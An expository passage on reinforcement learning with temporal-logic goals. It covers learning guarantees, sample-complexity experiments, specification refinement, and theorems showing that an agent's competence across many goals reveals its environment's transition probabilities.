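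A fixed horizon is simpler than discounting, but it removes the distinction between some goals. On finite histories, "always eventually Done" and "eventually always Done" both mean that the machine is Done at the last step.

One can instead keep the goal and accept a weaker guarantee. In 2019, Pranav Ashok and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs for a chosen time and then returns a policy and a bound on its error. The bound may be 1, which is uninformative, but the user can see when this happens.

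A weaker demand is *learning in the limit*, where the policies must approach the best success probability eventually, with no promise about when. Whether this was possible for all LTL goals was an open problem in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solved it in 2024 by means of average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues reach the same end without rewards, by guessing the smallest transition probability:

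1. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every positive probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ. It collects enough samples to find a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, with failure probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, if the assumption is true.
2. From some stage on, the assumption is true.
3. A finite process has finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best ones and the next best. Once 2⁻ᵏ is below this gap, a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best is exactly optimal.
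4. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After the last failure, every policy is optimal.

In the repair example, the smallest probability is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so both conditions hold from stage 4 on. The chance of any failure from then on is at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. If careful attempts succeeded only once in a thousand tries, the guarantee would begin at stage 10. The agent cannot tell at which stage the guarantee begins, so it never knows that it has finished.

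### Experiments with trained agents

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms need more samples as p falls, as their theorem implies. They ran several on the two-action environment for "eventually reach the target", with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each setting they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For every p this frequency rose towards 1 with more samples, but the number needed to reach 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. Other algorithms and a second environment gave similar results. Since a user does not know p, they can infer little from a successful run in one environment about how much data the next one needs.

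Experiments by Perez and colleagues suggest that the guarantees require far more data than necessary. In one, an agent on a small grid has to visit two squares infinitely often and avoid a trap. Each move goes in either of two directions with probability 0.4 each, and fails with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and a recurrence time of 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets k, the number of samples of each action in each state, to about 71 million. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it produced was optimal, although the theorem guaranteed only a success probability within 0.3 of the best. In a second environment, a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

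Larger environments need neural networks, and most of these guarantees no longer apply. *DeepLTL* trains one network to follow many formulas, including formulas it was not trained on. During training, the agent practises random sequences of tasks of the form "reach this while avoiding that". Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton, searches it for every path to a cycle through an accepting state, and turns each path into such a sequence. The agent then follows the sequence the network scores highest from its current position.

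Planning over whole sequences matters for a task like "reach blue, then green". An agent that takes one subtask at a time heads for the nearest blue zone, even if another blue zone is much closer to green. If the task is to reach either green or yellow while avoiding blue, the agent should pick whichever it can reach more safely. Jackermeier and Abate report higher success probabilities and faster completion than earlier methods, in both discrete and continuous environments. They discount every time step, so their agents may accept a slightly lower success probability to finish sooner.

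An agent can also get more from each sample because it knows the automaton in advance. From one observed move of the machine, it can work out what would have happened for every value of the memory, not only the current one. Shao calls this "counterfactual imagining" and uses it in a learning algorithm that keeps a guarantee of optimality and needs fewer samples than earlier ones.

Sometimes the formula makes learning difficult. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to cross nine rooms by way of a middle region, part of which is a trap. Under the formula, arriving anywhere in that region counts as progress, so the robot may learn to enter the trap, from which it can never reach the goal.

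Their program, AutoSpec, splits a task into stages and trains a policy for each. If a stage succeeds less often than the user requires, the program examines sample runs and tries four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and adds places where runs failed to the forbidden region.
2. It adds a waypoint between the start and the target.
3. It removes starting points from which the agent failed.
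4. It looks for another route through the existing stages.

It keeps the first change that brings the stage above the threshold. In the experiments, agents used the refined formulas to learn tasks that existing methods could not learn from the original formulas.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every history that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so no policy is more likely to satisfy the refined formula than the original. The refinement helps only by making a good policy easier to find, and it can exclude good policies. For example, "no rushing until Done" is a refinement of "eventually Done". It does no harm while careful attempts can succeed, but if p = 0 it rules out the only action that could repair the machine.

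## What success at many goals reveals about an agent

Planning derives a policy from an environment model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. In 2025, Richens and colleagues showed how to derive a model from a policy and its goals. If an agent does nearly as well as possible at every goal in a large enough family, its choices determine its environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. This kind of competence is also one reply to the triviality objection.

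The theorem bears on an old dispute. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. But under their theorem, any deterministic policy counts as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

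The agent's policy takes a goal and the prefix as inputs, so one can give the same agent many different goals. A basic goal requires the history to be in a given set of states and actions *now*, at the *next* step or *eventually*. A goal can be a sequence of basic goals that the agent must complete in order, or several such sequences joined by "or". For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

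Within a sequence, only the first attempt counts. In the repair example, the LTL formula "eventually, the agent is careful in Waiting and the next state is Done" has success probability 1 if the agent is always careful, since it can keep trying. The sequence "eventually be careful in Waiting, next Done" fails if the first careful attempt doesn't lead to Done, so its best success probability is 0.1.

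An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its success probability is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best policy succeeds at a goal with probability 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change, and that the agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy. The environment must be *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other.

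### Betting on a transition

The repair example is not communicating, because Done and Broken are permanent. Suppose instead that a new waiting machine replaces each one that is Done or Broken, and that a rush succeeds with an unknown probability p. To find p, offer the agent this goal:

- start with idle, then rush N times, with *at most k* successes, or
- start with careful, then rush N times, with *more than k* successes.

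The first action commits the agent to one of the two bets. For p = 0.3 and N = 10, the best success probabilities are:

| k | Start with idle (at most k) | Start with careful (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal agent starts with careful when k is at most 2 and with idle when k is 3 or more. An observer who sees the agent switch at k = 3 estimates p as 3/10. The general argument has five steps.

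1. The agent can always get another waiting machine, so it can complete N rushes with probability 1. It cannot stop early while it is ahead, because the goal requires all N. The number of successes X therefore has a binomial distribution, whatever the agent does between rushes.
2. The best success probability is Pr(X ≤ k) after idle and Pr(X > k) after careful. An agent with failure rate δ can start with idle only if Pr(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ) · Pr(X > k), and the reverse holds for careful.
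3. Let k* be the smallest k for which the agent starts with idle. By step 2, Pr(X ≤ k*) and Pr(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
4. If δ = 0, both are at least ½, so k* is a median of X, which lies within 1 of the mean Np.
5. If δ is positive, k* can lie further out, but not far. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. So k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of Np.

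In the table, an agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives estimates from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The error bound

Each trial uses two basic goals and the first action uses one, so N trials need depth n = 2N + 1. Dividing the distance in step 5 by N gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.069 at depth n = 100 and 0.022 at n = 1,000. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, makes choices that determine p to within 0.065 at depth 1,000. This is because when k is far from Np, one bet is more than ten times as likely to succeed as the other, so even this agent has to pick the likelier one.

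The estimate can miss rare transitions. If p = 0.001, the error bound at depth 1,000 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0015. This is larger than p, so the estimate can be 0 even though the transition sometimes happens. Missing such a transition can lead to the wrong policy, as shown in the previous section.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent plans with one, since an enormous table of first moves would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This is right in the sense that training has to supply the knowledge somehow, but it leaves open what form the knowledge takes.

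Agents that are good only at immediate goals need not contain a model. In the original repair example, the best action for "next Done" is rush because 0.8 is more than 0.1, and it would still be rush if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4. The best choice for such a goal depends only on how the actions compare. Any set of best choices is therefore compatible with an environment where all actions have the same effects, and each transition probability in that environment could be anything from 0 to 1. So even a perfect record at immediate goals puts no bound on any single probability.

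### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. A program then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. Its mean errors include these:

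| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

No matter how much experience the agents had, they failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate stayed within 0.04. Going beyond depth 100 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

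All the agents planned with an explicit model, which the program could not access. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the extraction works, but it does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for average failure rates, which also covers agents that randomise. If an agent makes the worse of two bets with probability w, it falls short of the best success probability by the fraction w · (1 − worse/better). In the row for k = 3 above, this is 0.46w. So an agent with a low average shortfall can only rarely choose the worse bet when the other is much better. This version adds an error term proportional to the average shortfall, which more trials do not reduce.

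### Randomised agents and simpler goals

An agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a coin succeeds with probability ½ every time. That is at least half of the best possible probability, so its failure rate is at most ½ on every goal, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds for randomised agents with failure rates below ½, though with a larger error. For these agents, the observer looks for the k at which the more probable first action changes.

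Cifuentes also reduced the family of goals, which grows doubly exponentially with depth n, mostly because "or" can join so many sequences. Goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as "r successes in a row, or 100 failures in a row". If the probability of success is p = 0.3, an optimal agent chooses the successes for r = 29 and the failures for r = 30, and this switch places p between 0.297 and 0.302. With n trials, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. The program in the experiment above already used goals like these, although Richens and colleagues expected them to give weaker error bounds.

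This precision requires goals that even the best agent almost never achieves. With p = 0.3, a run of 29 successes has a probability of about 7 in 10¹⁶, and a run of 100 failures about 3 in 10¹⁶. An agent that chooses the less likely run loses almost nothing in absolute terms, yet its failure rate on that goal is above ½. Nobody could measure such a failure rate by counting successes, and an agent could hardly learn to do better by trial and error. In the original bets, by contrast, the better alternative always succeeds with probability at least ½.

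### Agents that see only part of the state

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that do not see the state, even when every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states, and an agent that acts at random will eventually make all N trials without noticing. Only its first action has to be right, and to choose it the agent has to know whether p makes "at most k" or "more than k" more likely. The agent can achieve the goal without ever learning that it did.

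The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. When every state looks the same, no choice between such goals depends on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might break the result too, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi, by contrast, concludes that success at goals about future observations need not reveal an environment's hidden transitions, because two environments with different transitions can produce the same observations. But a successful agent's memory must distinguish prefixes that call for clearly different predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result with discounted utilities instead of yes-or-no goals. Suppose rush and careful have swapped effects in some workshops, and nobody tells the agent which kind it is in. If it does nearly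 as well as possible in both kinds, its memory must differ between them by the time it has to choose.

### Knowing the world in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent with a deterministic, memoryless policy can keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every depth. For example, suppose an agent achieves 95% of the best success probability on some goal. If it must achieve that goal 45 times in a row, returning to the start each time, its success probability is less than 10% of the best possible. Their proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would the single goal, which is natural, but the definition allows a policy to treat the longer goal differently.

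They therefore certify one transition at a time. Their bets are between "exactly r successes in N trials" and "exactly r + 1". An optimal agent prefers r when p is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its switch locates p on a grid with steps of 1/(N + 1). With a failure rate δ below ½, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

The second term does not shrink as N grows. For p = 0.3, the three bounds compare as follows:

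| Bound | δ | 49 trials (depth 99) | 499 trials (depth 999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| Cifuentes, randomised agents | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Richens and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Cifuentes, randomised agents | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.027 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The new bound is much better for very reliable agents and worse for less reliable ones at great depth.

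The method needs the true value of p, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify, so it can audit what an agent knows but can't be used to learn about an unknown environment. In an experiment with 20 states and N = 100, 7.3% of the tested transitions passed for δ = 0.01 and 29.2% for δ = 0.1. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. It often went in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified transitions.

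Outside the certified transitions, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that does badly at a set of goals plans badly or has wrong beliefs. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false model in which such an agent does well. If the observer assumes that the agent plans well given its beliefs, the procedure of Richens and colleagues returns those beliefs, true or false.

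### What the yes-or-no form contributes

The proof needs bets with equal stakes, so it uses goals that join two alternatives with "or". Either alternative satisfies the goal equally well, so the agent's choice depends only on which is more likely. If success after idle were worth twice as much as success after careful, the agent would switch at a smaller k, and an observer would have to know the ratio of the two values to work out p.

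Success probabilities also have a natural zero, so "at least 90% of the best possible" has a definite meaning. Adding 100 to every value of a utility function doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it can raise a policy from 10% of the best expected utility to 99%. Yes-or-no goals are therefore convenient here but not necessary, because a version of the theorem for utilities can instead fix the scale first or measure the shortfall as a difference, as Yamin and colleagues do.

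### Environments with irreversible loss

The theorem applies only to communicating environments, where no damage is permanent. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have acquired world models because they had to succeed at the first attempt, perhaps at the risk of death. Because death is permanent, the theorem does not apply to environments where an agent can die.

Removing the careful action from the original repair example shows why the assumption matters. The agent can then rush only once, and nothing else happens by chance, so its best choice for any goal depends at most on whether success or failure is more likely. An agent could be optimal at every goal of every depth without knowing whether a rush succeeds with probability 0.51 or 0.99.

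Restoring the careful action changes this, because a failed careful attempt leaves the machine in Waiting and the agent can repeat it. An optimal agent offered "rush and reach Done, or be careful and fail m times in a row" chooses careful for m = 2, since 0.9² = 0.81 is more than 0.8, and rush for m = 3. If the first alternative is "rush and reach Broken", it chooses careful for m = 15 and rush for m = 16. These four choices alone imply that a careful attempt succeeds with probability between 0.086 and 0.104, and a rush with probability between 0.75 and 0.82. So an agent's choices can still reveal a good deal about the probabilities despite irreversible loss, if some other chance event is repeatable and can serve as a yardstick.

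### Which goals, and how many

Every goal in the theorem is a guarantee predicate, since a history that satisfies it has a prefix that confirms it. The theorem doesn't use safety or recurrence goals, and success at them can show much less. In the workshop with replacement machines, an agent can satisfy "no more than three rushes ever succeed" by never rushing. "Rushes succeed infinitely often" has a best success probability of 1 for every p above 0, so an agent can be perfect at it without knowing p. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

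The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only about N of them for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so using 49 trials for each combination takes about 98,000 goals. Searching for the switch by repeated halving reduces this to about 12,000. But a bet on 49 rushes, written out as sequences joined by "or", has 2⁴⁹ alternatives, more than 500 trillion, so in practice the agent would have to understand a shorter description such as "at most 15 of the next 49 rushes succeed".
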